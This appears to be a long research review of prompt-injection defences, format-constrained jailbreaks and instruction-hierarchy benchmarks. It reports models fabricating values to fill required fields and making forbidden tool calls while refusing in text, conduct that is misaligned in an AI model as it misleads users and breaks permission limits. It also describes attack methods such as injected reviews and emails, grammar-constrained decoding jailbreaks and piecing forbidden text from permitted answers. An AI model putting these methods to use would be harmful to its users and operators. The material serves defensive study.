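3. Ordinary code checks this handoff against the schema and adds fixed settings, such as the command that runs the tests.
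4. The privileged model looks up the file, edits the code around those lines and runs the tests. It never sees the bug report.

Jacob and colleagues argue that their numeric types are safe because a number cannot express a command. This differs from the argument about bits, because their definition of an integer has no upper limit, so a single integer could in principle encode a paragraph. Their argument therefore depends on the privileged model not decoding a number into a paragraph and obeying it. That seems likely, since nothing in its instructions tells it to, but it is a claim about the model's behaviour, not a mathematical guarantee. They do cap the length of lists to prevent attacks that rely on decoding. Limiting the range of each number would also make the capacity bound hold.

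They built three agents, each with and without the defence, and measured utility (the share of tasks the agent completed) and attack success rate (ASR). The table gives their results:

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
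| Bug fixing | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated website. It was tested on 500 requests, with five trials of each. The attacker wrote a product review containing an instruction meant to drive the agent away from that product. In the defended version, the quarantined model reduced each review to two integers, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for the review's relevance. If both integers run from 0 to 10, the pair carries at most log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits.

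The scheduling agent negotiated a time by email with another person's agent, which tried to extract private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model passed on only a list of proposed time slots from a fixed set. It kept the meeting's description, which might include a topic or a video link, in a variable that the software later inserted into the calendar event. The privileged model never read the description, but a malicious link in it could still reach the user through the calendar event.

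The defence did not measurably reduce utility for these two agents, and the differences of 0.6 and 1.0 points are too small to show that it helped. In bug fixing, however, the defended agent solved fewer than a third as many problems as the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing bug report. A file index and line numbers identify where the bug is, but not what the program should do instead.

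A narrow format is therefore more limiting when the privileged model needs more information for its task. A shopping agent can do without the wording of a review if it has a score, but a coding agent usually needs a description of the fault.

Jacob and colleagues expected the zeros in the last column, since the design prevents the injected text from reaching the privileged model, and they measured the ASR mainly to confirm that the software worked as intended. Each attack told an undefended agent to do something specific, such as leave a product page or create an unrelated file. None of the attacks tried to steer the numbers in the handoff, so the zeros don't measure how easily an attacker could do that.

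### How much JSON adds on its own

In these systems, narrow types and the separation of models work together. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tried to measure how much each contributes. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The task came from LLMail-Inject, an earlier public contest in which attackers try to make an assistant that summarizes emails send an unauthorized one.

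The contest had collected 461,640 attack submissions. Cheng and Tsao filtered these and removed duplicates, which left 22,899 attacks. They ran these against a single agent based on gpt-5-mini with no added defence, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then ran those 649 attacks against three defended versions of the agent.

With isolation, one agent read the emails and summarized them but could not send anything, while a second agent read only the summary and could send email. With JSON formatting, the summary had to be an object with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The table gives the number of successful attacks in each of the contest's four scenarios. "Retrieval" means that the software searched for relevant emails and added them to the prompt.

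| Configuration | Two emails | Ten emails | Retrieval | Retrieval, stealing budget data | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 149 | 211 | 116 | 173 | 649 (100%) |
| JSON only | 6 | 30 | 7 | 49 | 92 (14.18%) |
| Isolation only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.31%) |
| Isolation and JSON | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |

JSON alone stopped 557 of the 649 attacks, or 85.8%. Isolation alone stopped all but two, and adding JSON stopped those two as well. That extra contribution is too small to distinguish from chance. If each attack were an independent trial, zero successes in 649 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.46%, which is higher than the 0.31% for isolation alone.

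The 85.8% may also overstate what JSON achieved. Attacks have a 100% success rate against the undefended agent because the pool contains only attacks that had already beaten it. A model's output can vary between runs, so some of those attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao do not report rerunning them. They also left out the 22,250 attacks that had failed against the undefended agent, some of which might have worked against the JSON version.

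The capacity argument explains why JSON alone was weak. In that configuration, the agent that read the emails could also send email. The JSON schema restricted the agent's summary but not its calls to the email tool, so an attacker did not need to fit anything into the summary.

The schema was not narrow either, because the body summary was free text. Cheng and Tsao found that injected content leaked into 63.7% of the summaries when they used both defences together. Their filter for suspicious phrases in the summaries recorded them during the experiment but did not block them. They suggest that the leaked text did no harm because it had lost its persuasive context. The JSON format may have helped in that way, but this depends on how the receiving model reacts, not on a limit to what the format can hold. They did not test attacks designed to survive summarization, and they acknowledge that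 the defence would weaken if attackers managed to put effective instructions into the JSON fields.

### Wrong answers in the right format

A narrow output format limits how many outputs an attacker can choose between, but not how much damage the worst one can do. Suppose the refund model pays out whenever the sorting model sets a boolean that marks a message as a confirmed double charge. A fraudulent customer then only needs to get that boolean set to true. If each refund is worth $40, a thousand such messages cost the company $40,000, even though every object the sorting model produced fit the required format.

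Supporters of narrow formats accept that malicious or misleading input can still lead to a wrong result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in an assistant that sorts files with booleans or fixed categories, a malicious file can still end up in the wrong place. Jacob and colleagues exclude false or misleading inputs from the attacks they try to stop. In their example, someone could get a trading agent that reads social media to sell a company's shares by posting many negative messages about the company, without injecting an instruction.

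Their own shopping agent has the same weakness. A hostile reviewer who wants the agent to buy something else could inject an instruction that might make the quarantined model give a support score of 0 to a review that reads as praise. The reviewer could also just write a bad review. On this view, the defence limits an injection to what a dishonest reviewer could do without one, which is an improvement over an agent that obeys arbitrary commands. This is less reassuring when the decision itself has serious consequences, as in approving a loan or flagging a medical emergency.

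The bug-fixing agent is a less obvious case. Its handoff holds only numbers, but those numbers direct a model that has permission to edit code. An attacker who controls them could point the model to a working security check as if it contained a bug. The model might then damage the check, depending on its judgement and the project's tests. The study did not try such an attack.

How the software combines the answers can reduce the damage. In one of two designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, ordinary code combines them instead of another model, using a calculation that a few corrupted inputs cannot change much. Suppose 20 honest reviews each produce a score of 9 for a product's support, and an attacker's review produces a 0. The average falls to about 8.6, while the median stays at 9. The median would not protect against an attacker who posts 30 such reviews. A schema may also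 need a value for "cannot tell", since otherwise the model has to pick one of the ordinary answers even when it should decline.

Free text that bypasses the privileged model can also be wrong. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, an email could instruct the isolated model to return an empty summary, and the system would deliver it. The evaluation did not count attacks as successful if they only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. That definition is reasonable for a study of hijacked agents, but a user who relied on the summary would probably consider the attack successful.

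### When the attacker is the user

All of these systems protect a tool-using model from text written by a third party. The attacker writes an email, a review or a bug report and succeeds if the agent takes an action that its user did not want. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who writes the prompt and wants to read the harmful answer. Jacob and colleagues explicitly separate the two problems and address only prompt injection. FIDES, as evaluated, treats replies to the user as harmless and checks its policies only before tool calls. In Willison's design, the controller displays the quarantined model's summary without checking its content. An ASR of 0% in these experiments means that injected instructions did not make the agent take unwanted actions, but it does not measure whether a user could get the system to write something dangerous.

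The capacity argument holds for a single answer. A model that can return only "billing", "technical", "account" or "security" cannot write instructions for a weapon in one reply. But a user can send more than one message, so the format limits how much the model can output per reply, but not in total. Across k replies, answers from a set of N values can carry up to k × log₂ N bits. A forbidden text of 1,000 characters, stored at 8 bits a character, takes 8,000 bits, which could in principle be sent as 8,000 booleans, 4,000 four-way labels or about 1,200 integers from 0 to 100.

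*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship as restricting a model's inputs or outputs to a set of permitted strings, and shows that a user can combine permitted answers from separate conversations into a forbidden one. Even a system with only two permitted outputs can convey any text one bit at a time. The paper concludes that, in the worst case, censoring outputs alone is secure only if the model always gives the same answer.

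That result assumes a very capable and cooperative model. The model has to work out the forbidden text, convert it to bits and report the requested bit correctly each time. Since every request comes in a new conversation, it also has to work from the same text each time, which random variation in its answers could prevent. Glukhov and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 would struggle to do this perfectly but that later models might manage it. They also noted that a filter on the user's requests could block the attack, and that permitted answers are useless if the user must already know the forbidden text to assemble it. They suggested standard security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring might catch an account that sends thousands of odd requests.

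A more practical danger is that the answers are useful as they stand. Someone with some expertise may need only a few yes-or-no answers to get past an obstacle, and each question may look harmless on its own. *LLM Censorship* gives the example of a user who builds ransomware by combining individually ordinary functions. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), finds that splitting a forbidden question into permissible ones can extract the information. It also proposes a defence that randomizes responses to limit the total leakage, and shows that stronger safety guarantees of this kind make the model less useful.

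Despite these results, Glukhov and colleagues see value in a small set of approved outputs. A filter that judges the meaning of free text cannot determine from a harmless-looking sentence alone whether it is a coded version of something forbidden. A coded message is extremely unlikely to match any template on a short approved list, and the developer can inspect every template in advance. Names, dates and other details stay in separate variables, much as in Willison's design.

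To remove the risk from combined answers as well, the developer would have to restrict the inputs to a fixed list and check every possible combination of inputs and outputs. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this could take an unreasonable amount of resources. If the model also gave the same answer every time it received the same input, a lookup table could replace it.

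## The case that format demands weaken refusal

A format narrow enough to exclude dangerous text may also exclude the model's refusal. Safety training mostly teaches models to decline in prose, with sentences such as "I can't help with that." The support desk's schema, with its category, priority and summary, has no obvious place for such a sentence. A model that receives a dangerous request under this schema must break the format, put a refusal in the summary field or comply. If its developer has trained it heavily to follow formats, it may comply more often than it would in conversation.

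When the developer only asks for the format, the model can still refuse in prose, but the argument is that it does so less often. If constrained decoding enforces the format, the model cannot refuse in prose at all. In both cases the danger comes mainly from schemas that allow free text or harmful values, since a model that can return only the name of a support team can do little harm in one reply.

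### Why the first few words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training acted mainly on the opening of an answer. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, with base versions that had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then made the base models begin their answers with such phrases. Opening with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the base Llama 2's share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 68.6% to 2.1%, making it almost as safe as the safety-trained version.

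Qi and colleagues took ready-made harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the safety-trained model's probabilities differed from the base model's. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When they gave the safety-trained Llama 2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer as the start of its response, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

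They attribute this to the examples the model is trained on. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the harmful continuation, so training has little to penalize. Similarly, a format reward has nothing to correct when every sampled output already parses.

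An invented example shows why this could matter for JSON. Suppose that when a dangerous message reaches the support desk, the model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and with a brace 2% of the time, and that after a brace it puts dangerous text in the summary 60% of the time. Without constraints, 1.2% of its answers are harmful (0.02 × 0.60). Constrained decoding forces the brace, so 60% are harmful, even though the model's weights are the same. If safety training had also reduced the harmful share after a brace to 1%, only 1% of the constrained answers would be harmful.

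In their experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma, Qi and colleagues started the models' responses with the beginnings of harmful answers, which already commit the models to helping. These experiments do not show how the models would respond after an opening brace, which commits them only to producing JSON.

Their results also describe small models from 2023 and 2024, and further training could largely remove the weakness. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turned into a refusal. The share of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model's answer was made to open with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was made to open with 40. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. How deep a model's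 safety training goes therefore depends on its training data, and measurements on newer models are a better guide to current risk.

### Multiple-choice questions with no safe answer

Multiple choice is a simple format with no natural place for a refusal. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, each with four possible answers, all harmful, and translated them into English. They tested 14 models on the questions in seven formats, from the open question alone to increasingly explicit demands to choose an answer. The fifth format asked for a choice and a reason, and the last two asked for more detail.

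GPT-4o judged each response using three differently worded prompts, and the researchers settled disagreements. A response counted as a successful attack if it gave harmful help or endorsed a harmful option. A stricter measure counted only responses with concrete steps or other information that would make the harm much easier to carry out. On the stricter measure, the average success rate across all models rose from 5.0% for the open question to 51.7% for the fifth format in English, and from 4.7% to 53.4% in Chinese.

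The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the English questions by the looser measure. In the last column, the questions include a fifth option that lets the model refuse.

| Model | Open question | Choice with a reason | Choice with a reason, refusal option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
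| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For five of the six models, adding a place to refuse removed nearly all of the increase. This is good evidence that the missing refusal option contributed to the increase.

But the four answers also bring harmful ideas into the prompt, so the format was not the only thing that changed. When Chen and colleagues removed the answers and still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, its ASR on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. When they replaced the harmful answers with harmless ones, the stricter rate in four models fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%. A harmless answer gives the model a safe way to complete the task, so this result also fits the argument. But it suggests that the danger is greater when a user writes the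 options than when a company does, as at the support desk.

Adding demands to the prompt did not always raise the attack success rate. On the Chinese questions, Qwen3-Max's rate fell from 65.7% to 20.3% when the prompt also asked for a specific process. The more explicit request may have made the harm easier to recognize.

The looser measure is also hard to interpret. Under its definition, an option letter alone does not count as a success. Yet GPT-4o's ASR was still 30.0% when the prompt asked for only the chosen option, and human annotators were told to count any selection of a harmful option as a success. The stricter measure avoids this problem and shows the same overall rise.

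GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had low ASRs on the questions that people wrote, but in the fifth format their ASRs were 82.7% and 99.7% on a further set of Chinese questions that GPT-5 wrote. Chen and colleagues treat this set as a stress test because its wording differs and some of its questions may be closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. The low ASRs in the table may therefore not hold for other questions.

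Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could give them a chance to refuse. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and reasoning first did not restore refusal. It lowered the model's highest ASR across the seven formats from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese but made little difference in English (98.3% without reasoning, 99.7% with it).

### Refusing in text while calling a tool

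A tool call is a structured output with immediate consequences, because software runs the function the model names with the arguments it supplies. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse in text also refrain from harmful tool calls. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and tried to make them retrieve or expose sensitive data. They ran each request with three system prompts: one that was neutral, one that told the model to check that an action was authorized, and one that encouraged tool use. Of the 17,420 usable runs collected in February 2026, 3,887 used legitimate requests as controls.

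Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, so this step needed no model judge. Pattern matching detected refusals in the final text, and its labels matched GPT-5.2's on 97.1% of a subset.

With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs. The figure for the other five models ranged from 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 33% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 in between. Much of this gap comes from how often the models used tools at all. Claude called no tool in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

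Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make. This may underrate Claude's judgement. A model that properly refuses a request for forbidden data will often call no tool, so leaving out runs without tool calls also leaves out those refusals. Comparing how often each model uses tools on legitimate requests would help show how much of the difference comes from a general reluctance to use them.

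The study's main measure is the number of runs in which the model made a forbidden tool call but refused in its final text. With the prompt that told models to check authorization, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate with the prompt that encouraged tool use, making a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in text. With the same prompt, Claude made a forbidden call in only 7.2% of the runs where it refused in text.

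A model that makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its text may be less contradictory than it seems. The final text comes after the tool calls, so the model may look up the data, recognize the problem and refuse to pass the data on. The lookup is still a violation, but the refusal keeps the data from the user.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training acts mostly on text and only partly carries over to tool calls. One of their results limits this hypothesis by showing that safety instructions written in prose can influence tool calls considerably. Telling models to check authorization increased the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, including from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2.

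The study also cannot show that the tool-call format caused the violations, because the models had tools in every run. Measuring the format's effect would require giving the same models the same requests without tools.

### Filling in a field without evidence

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the question the same and changed the answer format, but its questions were unanswerable rather than dangerous. The model was shown 40 social-media posts, each with its number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people were reacting. It answered in prose, in JSON with a permitted value for insufficient evidence, or in JSON with required fields and no such value. A program scored the JSON answers, and a language model judged the prose.

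The table gives the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON with a value for insufficient evidence | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 98% of trials. When the schema had required fields, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. It never did so when the schema let it report insufficient evidence, which shows that it could detect that the evidence was missing.

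The effect is less clear in the other models. Most of the open-weight models already invented a reaction in nearly every prose trial, so the format could hardly make them worse. Haiku became more honest when fields were required, because it broke the format and explained in prose why it could not fill them in. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Usman notes that software expecting JSON will treat these honest answers as failures.

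A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list and give a representative quote in free text. It invented a sentiment for all 20 tickets, but in the quote field it always wrote that no quote was available. Restricting a field to a fixed list keeps out an attacker's text but also stops the model from adding an honest caveat there.

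Telling models not to guess helped little when the output had required fields. Usman gave six models a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment, and it made no difference for four of them, including GPT-5.5, although each model had only ten trials. In an earlier version of the test in prose, such an instruction had reduced fabrication from 39% to 4%.

PhantomFill measures fabrication, not harmful compliance. Declining to guess when evidence is missing may depend on different training from refusing to help with a crime. Usman's results show that such behaviour can change from one task to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the public's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields, but when given untranscribed calls, it refused all 20 times to fill in the form. GPT-5.5's result of 40 out of 40 shows that a required field can override a model's usual caution, but not how the model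 would respond to a dangerous request.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Chen and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, as did Usman when testing GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. These models could still refuse in prose, as Haiku did. Enforcing the format would have prevented such refusals.

Usman also tested five open-weight models. They invented answers in every trial when the prompt merely asked for JSON, and in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema was enforced. Enforcement therefore did not make them more honest, but with the rate already at 100%, the test could not have shown an increase in invented answers.

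Two papers report that enforcing an output format can defeat refusal. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that models complied with more requests for malicious code when an ordinary code grammar constrained their output. *Beyond Prompts* (2025), which it cites, also found that constrained decoding can steer models towards unsafe content.

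The table shows which effects each study can separate.

| Study | Compares a requested format with free text? | Compares enforced with unenforced output? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, but the harmful options change too | No |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | No, since every run includes tools | No |
| Usman | Yes, for fabrication | Yes, but only in models already at 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, for malicious code |

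Only the study by Zhang and colleagues can show how enforcing a grammar affects responses to harmful requests. They gave each model the same requests with and without the grammar, so the difference in responses comes from the constraint. The requests asked for code in both conditions, so the study does not measure how asking for code affects refusal.

A complete test would take harmful requests that the model normally refuses in prose and run each one with and without a format instruction, and each of those versions with and without enforcement. None of the four studies did this. Lee and colleagues separated the effects of the instruction and enforcement on accuracy in reasoning problems, and found that the instruction caused most of the loss. That result may not carry over to refusals, because a filter for valid JSON removes every refusal that begins in prose but leaves the correct answer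 to a reasoning problem available.

### Giving the model a way to decline

The simplest remedy is to add a schema value that means the model has declined. At the support desk, the category field could accept "declined", and the priority field could accept null so that the model does not have to rank a request it has refused. This can work well, as in the multiple-choice results, where Qwen3-Max's ASR fell from 66.0% to 1.0%.

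Some models rarely use the refusal option, however. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 2.0% of Chen and colleagues' trials, refused in its own words in another 33.3% and gave an unsafe answer in the rest. Usman also tested this model and four others with an enforced schema that let them report insufficient evidence. In 200 trials, none of the five used this option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for a less important field, which asked how controversial the post was. The option was therefore available, and at least two of the models could produce it. A developer has to test whether a particular model will use a refusal value before relying on it.

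The remedy also depends on who writes the schema. A company can add a refusal value to its own schema, but an attacker who writes the schema can leave it out.

Commercial services address this by exempting refusals from the schema. OpenAI signals a refusal with a separate field, and Anthropic with a special stop reason. The exemption allows the model to refuse but does not make it more likely to do so. Neither the multiple-choice study nor PhantomFill tested such exemptions, so their results do not show how often a model given a schema would use one to refuse.

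The developer's software also has to detect the refusal. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, users complained that the refusal value stayed empty in some calls even when the model refused. One user did get a refusal value from a call with a strict schema, so the problem may have affected only calls without one. The thread is weak evidence of a fault, but it is a reason to test refusal detection before deployment.

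### Checking the values

A developer can also check the output before anything acts on it. Cartagena and Teixeira tested such checks on tool calls, using rules that specified which users could call which tools and with what arguments. In some runs, software blocked any call that broke a rule and removed personal data from what the tools returned.

With the neutral system prompt, these checks reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. They did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls instead of refusing, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

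Such rules work best when the developer can list forbidden actions in advance. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules examined each call separately, so they would miss a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. For a free-text field, the developer needs a harm classifier instead of a fixed rule. Neither kind of check would catch GPT-5.5's invented sentiments, because each was a permitted and harmless value. To catch those, the developer must compare the answer with the evidence.

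### Training models to be safe inside a format

If models stop refusing under format demands because they learned to refuse only in prose, safety training should include formatted answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had ignored the refusal option, on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 ordinary ones paired with answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to zero. On 60 new ordinary questions, the model refused none, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

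The ordinary questions were necessary because, in a first attempt without them, the model learned to refuse the format itself and began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too. The final result is promising but limited, since zero successes in 60 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%, and the test used the same format as the training.

Zhang and colleagues developed a defence for enforced formats called CodeShield. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), with two kinds of preference for each malicious request:

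- The model should prefer a refusal in prose to harmless, unrelated code.
- It should prefer harmless, unrelated code to malicious code.

The model should therefore refuse when it can write prose, and write a harmless program when a grammar permits only code. Zhang and colleagues chose the harmless programs at random from a public collection so that the model would not learn a single fixed reply that an attacker could exclude. They paired each of 2,000 malicious requests with five of these programs, and added 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's skills.

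The table compares CodeShield with the original models and with DPO that taught only prose refusals. It gives the average ASR on two benchmarks of malicious-code requests, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge.

| Model | Added safety training | Unconstrained output | Enforced code grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Prose refusals only | 5.4% | 77.4% |
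| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeShield | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prose refusals only | 34.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeShield | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 54.5% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Prose refusals only | 9.5% | 46.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | CodeShield | 4.8% | 7.9% |

The most direct evidence that format demands weaken refusal comes from training models to refuse in prose. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this training reduced the ASR to 5.4% when the model could answer freely, but the ASR was 77.4% under an enforced grammar. The training pairs had also marked malicious code as the worse answer, but this was not enough to prevent it under the grammar. The training may have moved probability mainly to prose refusals, which the grammar then ruled out. CodeShield also made harmless code more likely than malicious code, and that preference still applied when the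 grammar allowed only code.

CodeShield modestly reduced the share of ordinary programming problems that two of the three models solved on a single attempt. The share fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for LLaMA3-8B, but rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues let an attacker revise the grammar up to ten times in response to the model's answers, the ASR ranged from 4.4% to 12.6%, depending on the model and benchmark. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100 sampled responses, which is adequate for the large differences in the table but not for the small ones.

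All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The defence also covers only code, which offers far more harmless alternatives than a JSON schema with a few required fields. CodeShield's harmless output also gives the receiving software no sign that the model has declined. At the support desk, a model that responded to a dangerous request with an ordinary billing object would pass every check and put a false record in the database.

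Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of Usman's untranscribed support tickets more usefully, returning a JSON object of its own design with a status of insufficient data and a reason. The object did not match the required schema, but a program could still read it and recognize that the model had declined. Usman suggests training models to respond this way when they cannot honestly fill in a required field.

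## Can hostile instructions make a model abandon its output format?

Hostile instructions can make a model abandon its output format if only an instruction in the prompt imposes that format. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many models dropped a format rule in the system message simply because the user asked for something else. The best recent models follow such a rule despite conflicting user requests more than 90% of the time, but some of them still change their format when text returned by a tool contains an instruction to do so. Correctly implemented constrained decoding prevents a model from leaving the format, but a hostile instruction can still affect what the model writes within it.

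### Contradictory rules in the system and user messages

Two studies from February 2025 showed how weak format instructions were at the time. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory rules. The pairs covered language, capitalization, word count, sentence count, whether to use certain keywords and how often to use a word. They put one rule in the system message and its opposite in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two. A program checked which rule each answer followed.

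The six models, all from 2024, followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When another instruction did, they obeyed only the system message's rule in an average of 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of answers. Telling GPT-4o in the system message that it must always follow the rule raised its share from 47.0% to 63.8% on short prompts, still well below the 90.8% it reached without a conflict.

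The outcome often depended on which format the model already preferred. When Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message without ranking them, all six models favoured lowercase over capitals and, in the sentence-count test, longer answers over shorter ones. None of the rule pairs involved JSON, but a chat model that usually writes prose may similarly prefer prose to JSON.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested format conflicts within a conversation. The system message set formatting rules, the user and the model had one exchange, and then the user sent another message. The table gives scores out of 100 for following the system message's format.

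| What conflicts with the system message | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Part of the earlier exchange | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| More of the earlier exchange | 59.5 | 73.2 |
| The user's latest message as well | 17.7 | 28.6 |

The largest drop came when the user's latest message contained the conflicting format request. When the latest message instead contained the required format and the conflicting one came earlier, the average recovered to 84.2. Models had learned to follow the most recent request. That suits a user who has changed their mind, but it is a problem for a developer who sets the format in the system message, because the user always writes after it.

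Zhang and colleagues found that when models failed the format tasks, they followed only the conflicting instruction in 87% of cases, partly followed both instructions in 10% and followed neither in 3%.

Both studies scored answers more leniently than a JSON parser would. Geng and colleagues removed any remark about the contradiction before checking an answer. Zhang and colleagues averaged a strict score with a looser one that could be calculated without the first or last line. The support desk's software would be unable to parse a JSON reply that began with a sentence such as "I notice that these instructions conflict", even if a correct object followed.

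When users in these tests simply asked for another format, they usually got it, so an attacker would hardly have needed a jailbreak against most of these models.

### How newer models respond to users

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of mostly newer models, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. The newest models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It ran each configuration through 2,688 scenarios five times.

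A generator builds each scenario from a family of rules. For the family "do not use a certain word", it might choose the word, write a system message that forbids it and add a user request that conflicts with the rule. It then attaches a test of whether the answer follows the rule. Code can check for a forbidden word or valid JSON, while a language model judges whether answers follow rules that depend on meaning. McCauley and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 300 responses and found no disagreements.

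In six of the families, the user creates a conflict with a format rule about forbidden words, forbidden or required languages, forbidden or required output formats, or disclaimers. Across all 32 configurations, models followed these rules 84.5% of the time. Only 24 of the 114 scenarios require a particular output format, so the average mostly reflects rules about wording and language.

Some requests openly ask the model to break a rule. Others ask for something whose natural answer would break it, such as a couple of examples when the system message forbids the word "example". Across all types of rule, average compliance with the rule was 85.8% for open requests and 83.1% for indirect ones. Requests without hostile wording are therefore also a risk. At the support desk, a customer who politely asks for a step-by-step explanation gives the model a reason to write prose.

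McCauley and colleagues also varied how strictly they worded the system message. The strictness levels mean different things depending on whether the conflict comes from the user or from a tool. The scores in this table cover all types of rule, not only format.

| Level | System message when the user causes the conflict | Compliance | System message when a tool causes it | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
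| 1 | States the rule | 78.3% | Gives no warning about tool output | 63.4% |
| 2 | Also closes loopholes and tells the model to ignore override attempts | 93.2% | Briefly calls tool output untrusted | 69.3% |
| 3 | Also prescribes a refusal | 85.0% | Warns in detail about prompt injection | 76.2% |

The second level raised compliance with the system's rules by 14.9 points over the first. In IHEval, by contrast, a general statement of the instruction hierarchy made no noticeable difference. The newer models may respond better to such warnings, or a warning may work better when it is attached to a specific rule.

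To pass at the third level, a model had to keep the original rule and also give the prescribed refusal. A model that kept the rule but refused in its own words would fail, so the lower score at this level does not mean that models broke the rule more often. A developer who uses this approach with JSON should write the refusal as a valid object, since a refusal in prose would break the format.

### Instructions hidden in tool output

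At a support desk, a conflicting instruction may arrive in a document the model retrieves while handling a message. McCauley and colleagues tested this kind of prompt injection separately. In a typical scenario, the user asks for a summary of the latest emails, and the email tool returns text containing an instruction the user did not write.

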